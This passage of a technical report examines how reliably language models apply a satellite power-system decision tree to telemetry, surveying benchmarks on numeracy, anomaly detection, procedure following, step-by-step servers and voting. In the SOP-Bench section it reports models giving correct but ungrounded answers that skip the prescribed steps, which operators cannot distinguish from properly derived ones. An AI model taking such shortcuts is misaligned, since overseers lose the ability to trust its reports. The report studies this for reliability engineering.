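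A model's internal representations of close numbers can also be hard to tell apart. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained simple programs, called probes, to estimate the size of numbers from the internal states of open models. Comparisons based on these estimates became less accurate when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and were no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15 percent. Probes trained to read the result of the comparison directly generally did better, so the models do more than estimate two sizes. For comparison, the −0.124 A in the charging run is 24 percent away from its threshold.

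The best current models can detect much smaller differences. In Yang and Wang's tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, including some only 0.01 percent beyond the limit, and raised no false alarms. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rejected none of six beams at 0.03 percent beyond the limit and all six at 0.1 percent. This is consistent with the model applying its own tolerance, although it also missed some larger violations. The right answer near the limit also depends on rounding, because many of the designs with small violations would be possible if the printed inputs were rounded. Telemetry is always rounded, so a tree needs a stated tolerance even if the model compares numbers perfectly.

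There is little evidence on how well models handle negative readings, since the quantities in Sasaki and colleagues' test were all positive. SpaceHMchat handled negative readings correctly in the published runs, although Di and colleagues explain the sign of the battery current only in their prompt for locating faults, not in the one for work conditions. Code can remove the need to interpret the sign by writing "charging at 0.124 A" in place of "−0.124 A", so that the model only has to check whether 0.124 is greater than 0.100.

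### Reading many channels at once

Thirty-three sensors, each read once per second, produce about 188,000 numbers in a 95-minute orbit. Even a short window can contain more readings than a model reports accurately. In the published charging run, the model lists battery currents as low as −0.164 A at step 4, but at step 7 of the same answer it gives the range as −0.126 to 0 A. The inspection at step 7 was therefore incorrect, although the result didn't change because both ranges are within the limits.

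Checking each channel separately also misses problems that arise from a combination of channels. Some of Iqbal's scenarios had several sensors at 70 to 95 percent of their limits at the same time. A US workplace standard for pollutants with similar effects divides each concentration by its limit and adds the results. A total above 1 is a concern. All five models mostly went through the sensors one by one, found each within its limit and declared the environment safe. The expected answers are more debatable for mixed scenarios, such as those that include heat or noise. The models missed these combinations much as the published step 7 misses an open-circuit pack. A rule about several channels has to be in the tree or in the code that prepares the readings.

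*Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models detect anomalies in telemetry without such rules. Its benchmark, ATSADBench, contains 108,000 data points of simulated satellite telemetry, recorded twice a second. Faults occur in a gyroscope or in a star sensor, which works out the satellite's orientation from the stars. The faulty sensor's output freezes, shifts by a constant amount or gradually drifts from the true value. Each of these three kinds of fault appears in three settings, making nine tasks: a single channel, many channels with the faulty sensor in use for steering, and many channels with the faulty sensor as an idle backup.

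The team used two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The latter is the larger of the two models behind SpaceHMchat. In one method, the model marked the anomalous points itself. In the other, it predicted the next readings, and large differences between the predicted and real readings counted as anomalies. Accuracy in the table is the share of windows in which the decision whether to raise an alarm was correct. The unbroken alarm is the length of the longest continuous alarm as a share of the anomaly's length. The ranges cover both models and, for many channels, both settings.

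| Method | Accuracy, one channel | Accuracy, many channels | Unbroken alarm, one channel | Unbroken alarm, many channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model marks anomalies | 0.45–0.53 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.22–0.37 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Model predicts readings | 0.70–0.71 | 0.41–0.57 | 0.55–0.68 | 0.04–0.07 |

Guessing would achieve an accuracy of about 0.5, so only prediction on a single channel gave useful alarms. Liu and colleagues found that, with many channels, the models mostly went wrong by mistaking normal fluctuations in other channels for anomalies. The data contained enough information to detect the anomalies, because a detection program trained on normal data had an average F1 score above 0.9 on the same tasks with many channels. The F1 score combines missed anomalies and false alarms and is 1 at best. The best average for a language model was 0.57.

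The tests with many channels also used shorter windows. The models received 500 to 1,000 points at a time for a single channel but only 10 to 20 for many channels. Those 10 to 20 points cover 5 to 10 seconds, which shows little of a slow drift, so the shorter windows may explain part of the drop. The team chose these window sizes because they worked best in preliminary tests.

Liu and colleagues also tried Qwen3-235B on 45 channels from a real satellite whose gyroscope failed in July 2022. The model flagged the failure promptly, but it also raised two false alarms in the normal period beforehand. Adding an example of normal data to the prompt removed the false alarms.

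A tree tells the model which readings to look at and what to compare them with, so these results don't measure how well a model follows one. They are relevant to the note in Di and colleagues' prompt about raising an alarm for abnormal features. That note asks for open-ended judgement, and the same base model did little better than chance at this kind of judgement on many channels. The results also support giving the model only the channels that each step uses. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* cites an earlier experiment in which irrelevant numbers in a maths problem lowered some models' performance by up to 65 percent.

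### Extracting the evidence first

A stronger approach is to let code find the relevant facts and give the model them instead of the raw readings. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 335 failures in three large business software systems. Each case came with 30 minutes of telemetry, such as processor load, response times and logs. The task was to identify some combination of when the failure began, which component caused it and why. A case counted as correct only if every requested item was right.

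In EviRCA, ordinary code works out what is normal for each series of measurements over the whole day, then looks for large deviations that last for several readings in a row. For each one, it writes an "evidence card" with the component, the start time, the measurements involved and a few possible causes. The model reads the cards, looks up details through a fixed set of tools and chooses the cause. It never receives the full raw data, and the start time in its answer comes directly from the card.

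| Method | What the model works with | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| EviRCA | Evidence cards from code | 40.6–43.9% |
| RCA-Agent | Raw data, which it explores by writing its own code | 13.1–13.4% |
| Oracle Sampling | Samples of raw data from channels that engineers chose | 14.6–15.2% |

The ranges cover two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. With DeepSeek, EviRCA also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens per case than RCA-Agent. Oracle Sampling scored low even though engineers had already picked out the important channels, so having the right channels was not enough when the model still had to interpret raw values.

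The approach improves results but makes the model dependent on the code. In 22.5 percent of the single-fault failures that EviRCA got wrong, the true component was not on any card, so the model could not choose it. In one of the three systems, this was true of almost 90 percent of the network faults it missed. In most of the other errors, the cards included the true cause but the model chose the wrong one. This kind of diagnosis is much harder than sorting a spacecraft into one of seven states, and the percentages would not apply to that task.

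### What to compute before the model sees the readings

For the power-system tree, code should prepare five kinds of quantity.

Code should count the readings in each window and note any gaps. Models count short lists exactly but fail beyond a length that varies by model. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one Google model counted long lists of integers, and 32 of its 47 wrong counts were exactly 100 too low. In data recorded once a second, an error of that size could hide a 100-second gap.

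Code should also convert all values to one unit with a fixed number of decimals and translate the sign of the battery current into "charging" or "discharging".

Code should also compute every quantity that combines several readings. In this tree, these quantities are the total load power minus the panel power, the difference between the highest and lowest pack current, and the change in each pack's voltage over the window. Li and Zhao do something similar for industrial sensors. Their code estimates what each sensor would show in normal operation, and the model receives a table of the measured values, the expected values and the differences between them.

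Code should also find the moments when the state changes. Di and colleagues' note on splitting segments leaves this to the model. Taken literally, the note would also apply to the joint-supply run, where load 1 is above the threshold and loads 2 and 3 are below it throughout. A battery current that wavers between −0.099 and −0.101 A would produce a new segment every few seconds. Code can instead wait until a channel has stayed beyond the tolerance for, say, ten readings in a row, and then give the model a separate set of values for each segment.

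Finally, code should compare each value with its threshold and give the model the result in words. When Yang and Wang gave three models the computed limit and told them whether the load or speed was above or below it, the models rejected 159 of 160 impossible cases. One model also rejected many valid designs, but it also did so without this help. Having the model run the calculation itself was not enough. With access to Python, Opus 5 accepted 28 impossible designs, and in 22 of those its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

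For the open-circuit example, the model's input at step 4 could look like this (the times are made up):

```
Window: 10:15:00 to 10:15:59, 60 of 60 readings present
Pack 2: 0.000 A, no current         not above 0.100 A
Pack 3: 0.440 A, charging           above 0.100 A
Pack 4: 0.440 A, charging           above 0.100 A
Difference between packs: 0.440 A   above 0.100 A limit
Step 4: CANNOT DECIDE, packs disagree
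```

The readings need to include the current of each battery pack. If the code passed on only the average, the model would receive a healthy-looking 0.293 A of charging, and no prompt could help it detect the broken pack.

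## How errors arise when a model carries out the steps

Even with a clear tree and well-prepared readings, a model can slip at any step. The simplest way to estimate how often a run fails is to assume that every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before it, and that a single mistake ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

p × p × ... × p (n times) = pⁿ

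Suppose the model gets 999 steps out of 1,000 right, so p is 0.999. A path of 4 steps succeeds with probability 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996, so about one run in 250 fails. A procedure of 95 steps succeeds with probability 0.999⁹⁵ ≈ 0.909, so about one run in 11 fails.

| Success per step | 4 steps | 95 steps | Length at which half the runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 38.5% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 90.9% | 693 steps |
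| 0.9999 | 99.96% | 99.1% | 6,931 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If each step succeeds with probability p, the success rate for the whole run falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it allows runs about ten times as long at the same success rate. On a four-step path, it cuts failures from 39 to 4 per thousand runs.

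Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as a guide, because real models don't have a constant p and sometimes correct their own mistakes.

### Long procedures without branches

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, measured how accuracy changes with length. They tested 15 models on 55,000 examples of step-by-step arithmetic. Each procedure starts from two numbers, x and y, and every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides to get a new value. The example in their prompt has x = 5 and y = 8:

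1. S3 = x + y = 13
2. S4 = y × S3 = 104
3. S5 = S4 / y = 13
4. S6 = S5 − y = 5
5. S7 = y × S6 = 40

The model has to return 40. Only its first answer counts, and that answer must match the true value to three decimal places. On average, the models got 63 percent of the 5-step procedures right and 20 percent of the 95-step ones. In an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, the average for the 5-step procedures was 61 percent. The breakdowns below come from that version.

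Some procedures also require the model to use earlier values. Average accuracy was 18 percentage points lower when a step could need any of the previous seven values than when each step used only the latest value and y. The procedures that need earlier values all mix the four operations, while 20 of the 25 sets that don't need them use a single operation throughout, which is easier. If the comparison includes those 20 sets, it overstates the effect of needing earlier values.

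No single value of p fits the two averages. A success rate of 63 percent over 5 steps implies a p of 0.912, but then less than 0.02 percent of the 95-step runs would be correct. A success rate of 20 percent over 95 steps implies a p of 0.983, but then 92 percent of the 5-step runs would be correct. The implied p is higher for the longer procedures, and there are more likely explanations for this than the models getting better at each step.

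One explanation is that the pool contains very different models. If six of ten models get 98.85 percent of steps right and the other four get only 69 percent, the good ones succeed in 94 percent of 5-step runs and the poor ones in 16 percent, for an average of 63 percent. On 95 steps, the good ones succeed in a third of runs and the poor ones almost never, for an average of 20 percent. These match both published averages, although no model's per-step accuracy p depends on length. The poor models account for most of the failures on short procedures, and almost all the successes on long ones come from the good models.

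The models actually tested are at least as varied, ranging from 1.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The smallest got only 11 percent of the addition-only procedures right and 2 percent of the multiplication-only ones. Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B also did badly even on short procedures, while OpenThinker2-7B, which is the same size, was highly accurate on them. The average at 5 steps is therefore a poor guide to how a good model would do on a path of that length.

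Missing answers can have the same effect. A constant p of 0.987 would fit both averages if a third of runs at every length gave no usable answer. The actual share of runs with a readable answer fell as the procedures got longer, by 25 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps overall and by 61 points for one model. Missing answers could therefore account for up to 25 of the 41 points of lost accuracy, though many of those runs might have been wrong anyway. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked the models both to show every intermediate step and to output only the final answer.

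The choice of arithmetic also affects how well accuracy measures whether a model follows the steps. A model can skip the steps of a procedure that adds y to x 95 times by computing x + 95y. Starting from 0.5 and multiplying by 0.5 fifteen times gives about 0.00002, which rounds to 0.000, so a model can be right without having done the steps. Multiplying larger numbers instead makes a correct answer harder to reach, because some results were around 10¹⁹⁰ and the model had to get every digit right. Overall, accuracy was 32 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. The spacecraft tree doesn't have this difficulty, because a telemetry reading doesn't get longer from one step to the next.

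Panda and colleagues also counted the steps that the models wrote out. As the procedures got longer, the share of answers with the right number of steps fell from 71 to 47 percent, while the share with too few rose from 24 to 51 percent. One Nvidia model instead increasingly added steps that weren't in the procedure. On a short path, an operator could spot a missing or invented step at a glance, but a wrong number inside a step is harder to notice.

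### Choosing a branch

The arithmetic procedures follow a fixed sequence, whereas a model tracing a computer program has to work out which step comes next. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested 14 models on short Python functions. Each model received a function and an input, and had to predict the exact output. The team then ran the programs and counted the decisions in each run, meaning every time the program checked a condition, so a loop added new decisions each time it repeated.

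| Decisions during the run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 59% |
| 2–3 | 55% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 6–15 | 48% |
| 16–27 | 45% |
| 28–613 | 34% |

The drop from 59 to 47 percent looks worrying because a spacecraft path contains two to four decisions that determine the state. Accuracy then barely changes until there are more than 27 decisions, which the compounding law can't explain. If every decision reduced accuracy as much as the first few, only about 27 percent of the predictions with around 12 decisions would be right. The programs also differ in other ways, and many of the later decisions repeat the same loop check. Eleven of the 14 models are open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

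Google's Gemini 3 Pro did not become less accurate on programs with more decisions. It predicted over 99 percent of the outputs correctly, and its rare mistakes tended to fall on programs with fewer decisions. It made only a few dozen mistakes, so this is weak evidence that decisions help. But a handful of decisions is evidently not an obstacle in itself for a strong model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was less dependable. It also got 99 percent on the benchmark's original inputs, but only 80 percent when Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs and about 76 percent when they renamed the variables, which doesn't alter what a program does. It may have seen the original examples in training. The settings may matter too, because the team used the defaults, and if GPT-5.2 answers without thinking first by default, it had to run the whole program without writing out any steps. A model that scores perfectly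 on one satellite's channel names and data may therefore not do so on the next satellite's.

GPT-5.2's errors were also concentrated in certain programs. It was right on about 80 percent of the changed inputs, and each program had ten of them. If its errors had been independent, it would have got every output right for only about 10 percent of the programs, but it did so for 56 percent. Errors on telemetry would probably also cluster in certain situations, such as when currents are close to a threshold.

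Some of the changed inputs made a program crash, so the correct prediction was the error Python reports. GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15 percent of these cases and mentioned no error in the rest. The prompt had asked for an output without mentioning crashes. After the team added an instruction and an example about crashes, GPT-5.2 got 81 percent right and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 49 to 98 percent. This supports including the "cannot decide" results in the repaired spacecraft tree, and suggests adding an example of their use to the prompt.

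#### Wrong turns and skipped steps

Business procedures written in ordinary language are closer in form to the spacecraft prompt. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 397 tasks from 23 procedures for jobs such as handling restaurant bookings or classifying complaints. The procedures average about 5,000 tokens. Some are wide, with up to three levels and about 58 possible endpoints, and others are deep, with long chains of dependent steps.

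The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on, scored 64 out of 100 on the deep procedures and 32 on the wide ones. A well-formatted wrong answer still earns 20 points, so the model got only about 55 and 15 percent of the answers right. In the wide procedures, the models often took the wrong branch. In the deep ones, they skipped intermediate steps, typically because they assumed the conditions for a later step were already met. An ungrounded "discharge" that skips the load check would be the same kind of error.

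These scores are a pessimistic guide to how well a model would apply the spacecraft tree. The team chose cases that users had found troublesome, and many involve people changing their minds or sarcasm, which telemetry doesn't contain. Claude Opus 4 gave 227 well-formatted wrong answers. It strayed from the procedure in 151 of them and misread the conversation in 149, and some answers had both errors.

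A follow-up experiment helps explain these errors. Accuracy rose sharply when the team asked about only one rule but left the whole procedure in the prompt. Removing the rest of the procedure added little, so having to apply many rules at once was a bigger problem than the length of the prompt. In a task about response times, Claude Opus 4 went from 40 percent correct on the full task to 90 percent on a direct question. Giving the model one step at a time takes advantage of the same effect.

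#### Losing the place in a fault tree

*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses fault trees from engineering. A fault tree starts from a failure of the whole system and breaks it down into possible causes. Its "and" and "or" gates specify whether all the causes below a point must be present or one is enough. Unlike the spacecraft tree, a fault tree can require the model to explore several branches and backtrack. The 126 trees cover 24 fields, including aerospace, and have 140 nodes on average.

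The model questions a simulated user about one possible fault at a time and suggests repairs. The user gives vague answers and, partway through, corrects an earlier answer, so the model has to go back. A case counts as solved only if the model finds exactly the right set of faults.

| Faults in the case | Average turns needed | Solved by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Solved by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 20 | 70% | 57% |
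| 3–4 | 43 | 50% | 51% |
| 5 or more | 63 | 41% | 44% |

Gemini's three results fit the compounding law surprisingly well, implying success rates per turn of 0.983, 0.984 and 0.986. GPT-5's rates range from 0.972 to 0.987, which suggests that some of its failures were largely unrelated to length.

For four of the five models, about half or more of the wrong actions were planning errors. Typically, the model asked again about a part the user had already described, even when its reasoning showed it had enough information to move on. Between 10 and 15 percent of the wrong actions were path errors, such as leaving a branch before finishing it, and the models almost never detected these. The models also misread the tree's structure, including its gates, but less often than they made planning errors.

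A model has far less opportunity to lose its place in a spacecraft decision tree, because the path never returns to an earlier question and all the readings are available from the start. The layout of the tree may still matter. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better at every difficulty level when the prompt nested each node's branches beneath that node than when it listed nodes and connections separately. The nested version was also less than half as long.

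### What chained reasoning adds

Most models can't work through many steps without writing anything in between. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to words, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. Each step is to look up a number and add it to the total. The prompt supplies all the knowledge needed and the task requires no planning, so any errors come from carrying out the steps.

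DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its thinking counterpart, completed more than 100. "Thinking" here means reasoning that a model writes before its answer and that its developers have trained by rewarding correct results. The model writes down each partial total and can use it for the next addition. *SOP-Maze* makes a similar comparison for branching procedures. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46 with thinking and 35 without, and Claude Opus 4 scored 44 with thinking and 38 without.

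The drawback is that mistakes stay in the text too. In another version of the dictionary test, the model received one word per turn and replied with the new total, without thinking. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but in more than half of the runs it made a mistake within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so mistakes accumulated faster than the compounding law predicts.

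To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, some deliberately wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect. The more wrong answers the team inserted, the more mistakes the models made. One of these models was a non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B, the base model in the Xi'an comparison. This probably happens because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible way to continue a conversation full of them.

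Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the software dropped the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn was close to a fresh start. A non-thinking model asked to reason step by step still became less accurate as the number of earlier mistakes rose. Asking it to check its own answers helped only partly, but deleting the earlier conversation worked.

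This is a reason to start a new SpaceHMchat conversation for each check, since a wrong work condition from an hour ago may otherwise still be in the model's context. The model's thinking phase before each answer should reduce this danger.

However, the experiment covers only mistakes in earlier turns, not mistakes within the reasoning for the current answer. If a model wrongly writes "shadow" at step 1, it will usually go to step 6, which has no instruction to go back. A thinking model can reconsider, but when the ones in *SOP-Maze* wavered between two branches and picked the wrong one, they tended to stay on it.

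### What to expect on a path of three to five steps

Length alone should cause few failures on the spacecraft tree. Among the thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432, and GPT-5 could add up 2,176. Under the compounding law, these lengths correspond to success rates per step of about 0.998, 0.9995 and 0.9999. At those rates, a four-step check would give a wrong result between 4 and 74 times in 10,000. The test required looking up a number and adding it, while the tree requires comparing a reading with a threshold, but neither is hard for such models.

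All three models date from 2025 and are no longer the best available. Their results are still a better guide to frontier models than the average from Panda and colleagues, whose study included no commercial models. Gemini 3 Pro's results are also a better guide than the average decline with the number of decisions. The *SOP-Maze* and *JFTA-Bench* scores also come from 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored perfectly on Yang and Wang's impossible designs, which is encouraging for a single hard judgement but doesn't show whether a model keeps to a prescribed path.

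Steps in the spacecraft tree also depend less on earlier results than steps in the arithmetic do. If a model miscalculates S4 in the arithmetic example, S5 will be wrong too. In the tree, every question is about the telemetry, and an earlier answer only determines which question comes next. A mistake at step 1 sends the model to the wrong question but doesn't change the load currents. This makes the mistake easier to catch, because code or a second model can check each answer against the readings without redoing the earlier steps.

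But the steps are not equally difficult, so the pⁿ formula is misleading for a short path. The chance of success is the product of a different probability for each step. Suppose three steps are easy, with a success rate of 0.9999 each, and the fourth involves a current close to its threshold, where the model succeeds 95 percent of the time. The whole run succeeds about 95 percent of the time, and making the easy steps perfect would change that very little. In this tree, the difficult steps are likely to be steps 4 and 5, which separate the three kinds of charging, and step 3 when the panels produce only just enough power.

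Difficult readings also recur. A satellite with a 95-minute orbit may charge its batteries about fifteen times a day, and the current crosses the −0.1 A threshold during each full charge. A model that misjudges readings at that crossing will do so repeatedly across a whole constellation, even though its average accuracy over all checks still looks excellent.

The fifty correct results from Xi'an are consistent with this account but don't show how small the error rate is. If each task had four steps and errors were independent, a model with a success rate of 0.999 per step would get all fifty right 82 percent of the time. A model with a rate of 0.99 would do so 13 percent of the time, yet in regular use it would get about one task in 25 wrong.

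## Dividing the work between the model and ordinary code

Giving a model less to do is one way to reduce its errors. Applying a decision tree means reading the telemetry, answering each question and picking the next step. In SpaceHMchat the model does all of this, but ordinary code could take over any part of it.

| Arrangement | Reads the data | Answers each question | Picks the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
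| Whole tree in the prompt | Model | Model | Model |
| Step server | Model, a few channels at a time | Model | Server |
| Fixed program | Program | Program | Program |
| Model-written program | Program | Program | Program |
| Voting | Several copies of the model | The copies, by vote | Code |

Engineers can write the program that applies the decision tree themselves, or a model can write it once from the tree, and engineers then review and test the code before anyone relies on it. Both programs work the same way once they are running. During operation, the model only turns an operator's request into a call to the program and describes the result.

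### The power-system tree as a server and as a program

A step server stores the tree as a table and sends the model one question at a time. Only the first entry of the table appears here:

```
TREE[1]:
    question   "Is the solar panel voltage above 1 V?"
    channels   panel voltage
    yes        record "sunlight", go to 2
    no         record "shadow", go to 6

step = 1
while step is not "end":
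    readings = select(telemetry, TREE[step].channels)
    answer = ask_model(TREE[step].question, readings)
    save(step, readings, answer)
    step = TREE[step].next[answer]
```

For the joint-supply run, the server would call the model four times. The first call would contain the question about the panel voltage, along with three readings of about 20.9 V. The model would reply "yes", and the server would look up step 2, so the model never has to keep track of its place in the tree. It also can't jump straight to "joint supply", because no call requests a work condition. The server works out the condition from the yes and no answers, so one wrong answer can still produce a wrong result.

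A fixed program makes all the comparisons itself:

```
def work_condition(satellite, time):
    r = load_readings(satellite, time)
    if r.panel_voltage > 1.0:                            # step 1
        if any(i > 0.5 for i in r.load_currents):        # step 2
            if r.total_load_power > r.panel_power:       # step 3
                state = "joint supply"
            else:
                state = "shunt"
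        elif all(i < -0.1 for i in r.pack_currents):     # step 4
            if r.voltage_rise > 0.05:                    # step 5
                state = "constant-current charging"
            else:
                state = "constant-voltage charging"
        else:
            state = "trickle charging"
    elif any(i > 0.5 for i in r.load_currents):          # step 6
        state = "discharge"
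    else:
        state = "idle"
    return state, check_ranges(r, state)                 # step 7

request = model.extract(question)        # which satellite, what time
result = work_condition(request.satellite, request.time)
reply = model.describe(question, result)
```

The model does only the tasks given to it in the last three lines. A version for real use would also need the repaired tree's "cannot decide" exits and would return the readings and the answer for each step.

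Writing the tree as code also forces the programmer to decide whether "each" in steps 2, 4 and 6 means `any` or `all`, and lets a reviewer see the choice.

### Releasing one step at a time

The main evidence on step servers comes from office and industrial procedures. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of standard operating procedures, which are written instructions for routine jobs. Its first version has 1,811 tasks in ten fields, including patient registration, aircraft inspection and the classification of dangerous goods. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the procedures, data and software tools, and people checked the drafts. The team then made some procedures harder by adding irrelevant detail and near-duplicate tools.

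To complete a task, a model has to call the right tools, use what they return and give a final decision. Nandi and colleagues tried two set-ups, which succeeded on 27 and 48 percent of the tasks. On a later version of the benchmark, Claude 4 Opus reached 72 percent.

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) used 13 fields from the benchmark to compare two ways of giving a model the same procedure. The first put the whole text in the prompt. In the second, a server released one step at a time and waited for the model to report the outcome before releasing the next. They ran 15,475 trials with four open models: the small Ministral 3 8B and the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5.

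A run counted as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the expected tools. A correct answer from any other run counted as ungrounded. The table covers 12 of the 13 fields, because the other one branches too widely for this measure. Each cell gives two percentages of trials, the first with the whole procedure in the prompt and the second with one step at a time.

| Model | Followed the procedure | Correct but ungrounded | Correct and grounded | All correct answers |
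|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 → 95 | 4.5 → 0.3 | 61.0 → 67.5 | 65.5 → 67.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 → 97 | 3.1 → 0.2 | 78.6 → 79.0 | 81.7 → 79.2 |
| GLM 5 | 92 → 99 | 2.1 → 0.2 | 84.8 → 82.0 | 86.9 → 82.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95 → 99 | 2.3 → 0.2 | 85.5 → 83.8 | 87.8 → 84.0 |

Adherence rose for every model, and ungrounded answers almost disappeared. The method itself accounts for part of this, because the server withholds each step until the model has reported on the previous one. The four models could still have reported steps without carrying them out, but they mostly didn't.

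The effect on accuracy is less clear. Ministral's rate of correct, grounded answers rose by 6.5 points, but its overall accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. About two-thirds of its gain in grounded answers came from replacing correct answers that had been ungrounded. The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of overall accuracy because they reached fewer right answers through shortcuts, and properly executed runs didn't make up the difference.

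The loss is clearest in a set of 90 tasks about verifying businesses. When the prompt contained the whole procedure, 31 to 49 percent of each model's correct answers were ungrounded. When the models received one step at a time, only 0 to 8 percent were ungrounded, but there were fewer correct answers. DeepSeek went from 73 correct answers, 36 of them ungrounded, to 35, all grounded. The shortcut was more accurate, but an operator can't distinguish its answers from properly derived ones, and its answers may not reflect a change to a threshold.

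#### A stricter measure of adherence

Requiring only half of the expected tools is a lenient standard. It also ignores the order of the calls, their inputs and whether the model used the results. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the improvement reversed for two models. GLM 5 fell from 87 to 84 percent and Kimi K2.5 from 89 to 83 percent.

This doesn't prove that they followed the procedures less well. Some tasks can properly end early, and SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each task needs. Ministral gave fewer ungrounded answers when it worked one step at a time, under every definition of "ungrounded" that Schabert and Peters tried. For the larger models, the result depends on the definition.

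The comparison is also slightly biased toward the step server, because the team corrected several procedures before the main trials using records from step-by-step runs on the same tasks. It had no equivalent records for the other method.

#### Losses on branching procedures

Step-by-step delivery did worst on procedures with many branches. Averaged over the four models, the share of correct grounded answers fell by 21.6 points in video classification and by 14.0 points in one referral-abuse detection procedure. The biggest gain, 39.8 points, was in detecting traffic spoofing, where Ministral and DeepSeek had scored less than 10 percent with the whole procedure in the prompt.

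The spacecraft tree is almost entirely branches, so the losses are more relevant to it than the average. Schabert and Peters attribute them to the model's inability to look ahead. Their server fixed the sequence of steps before the run, and the model had to work out which steps applied to its case without seeing the remaining ones. They suggest that a future server could choose the next step from the results so far, as the pseudocode above does. The questions in the power-system tree also make sense on their own, so the model has little need to look ahead. These are reasons to expect smaller losses, but the study didn't test such a server.

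Choosing the branch in code should also make the system more predictable, because the server then allows only the paths in the tree. Ministral used an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per field when the prompt contained the whole procedure, and about one and a half times as many when it was given one step at a time.

The extra calls made the runs 2.1 to 2.9 times as expensive. Kimi K2.5 took 81 seconds per task instead of 37. Much of the cost came from resending the whole conversation at every step. A spacecraft server could send each question without the earlier conversation, which would be cheaper and keep an early mistake out of later questions.

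#### The effect of clearer wording

Both methods used procedures that the team had rewritten in more formal terms. For DeepSeek, this rewriting mattered more than whether it received the procedure in the prompt or one step at a time. It averaged 61 percent of tasks correct with the original wording, 83 percent with the formal version in the prompt, and 78 percent with the formal version given one step at a time.

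The rewrite used the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY as internet standards define them. These words alone made almost no difference in early experiments. The version that worked also named the exact tool and inputs for each step, gave the thresholds and covered unusual cases. Engineers with a vaguely worded tree should therefore fix the wording before building a server.

Clearer wording also made the correct answer easier to guess. Ungrounded answers rose from 0.3 to 5.1 percent of DeepSeek's correct answers, so its accuracy increased by 21.8 points but its grounded accuracy by 17.8.

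### Voting on each step

A step server still depends on a single answer to each question. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question several times and counted the answers. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

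Each call covered a single move. The model received the current position, the previous move and a rule with two branches. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that didn't move the smallest disk. The task was much like applying a small decision tree a million times, except that each answer also had to include the new position for the next call.

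The software kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, wrong votes all agree with each other and the required lead is k, the chance of a wrong decision is

(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

| Chance that one answer is right | Error without voting | Error with a lead of 2 | Error with a lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,802 | 1 in 970,300 |
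| 95% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 362 | 1 in 6,860 |
| 40% | 60% | 69% | 77% |

Errors fall quickly in the first two rows because a wrong answer wins only if it comes up three more times than the right one. Voting works even better when the wrong answers differ, because the votes for them are split. A yes/no question doesn't have this advantage because it has only one wrong answer.

Each step takes about k / (2p − 1) calls, where k is the required lead in votes and p is the success rate of a single call. For a lead of three and a 99 percent success rate, that is just over three calls. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it rises slowly as tasks get longer. With a lead of three, a four-step spacecraft check would need at least 12 calls. The calls within each step could run in parallel, so the check would take little longer than with one call per step, but it would cost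 about three times as much.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. Its error rate was around one in a thousand for short answers but rose to about one in ten for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. The software therefore discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and prompted the model again. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. At an error rate of one in a thousand, it would have made about a thousand mistakes without voting.

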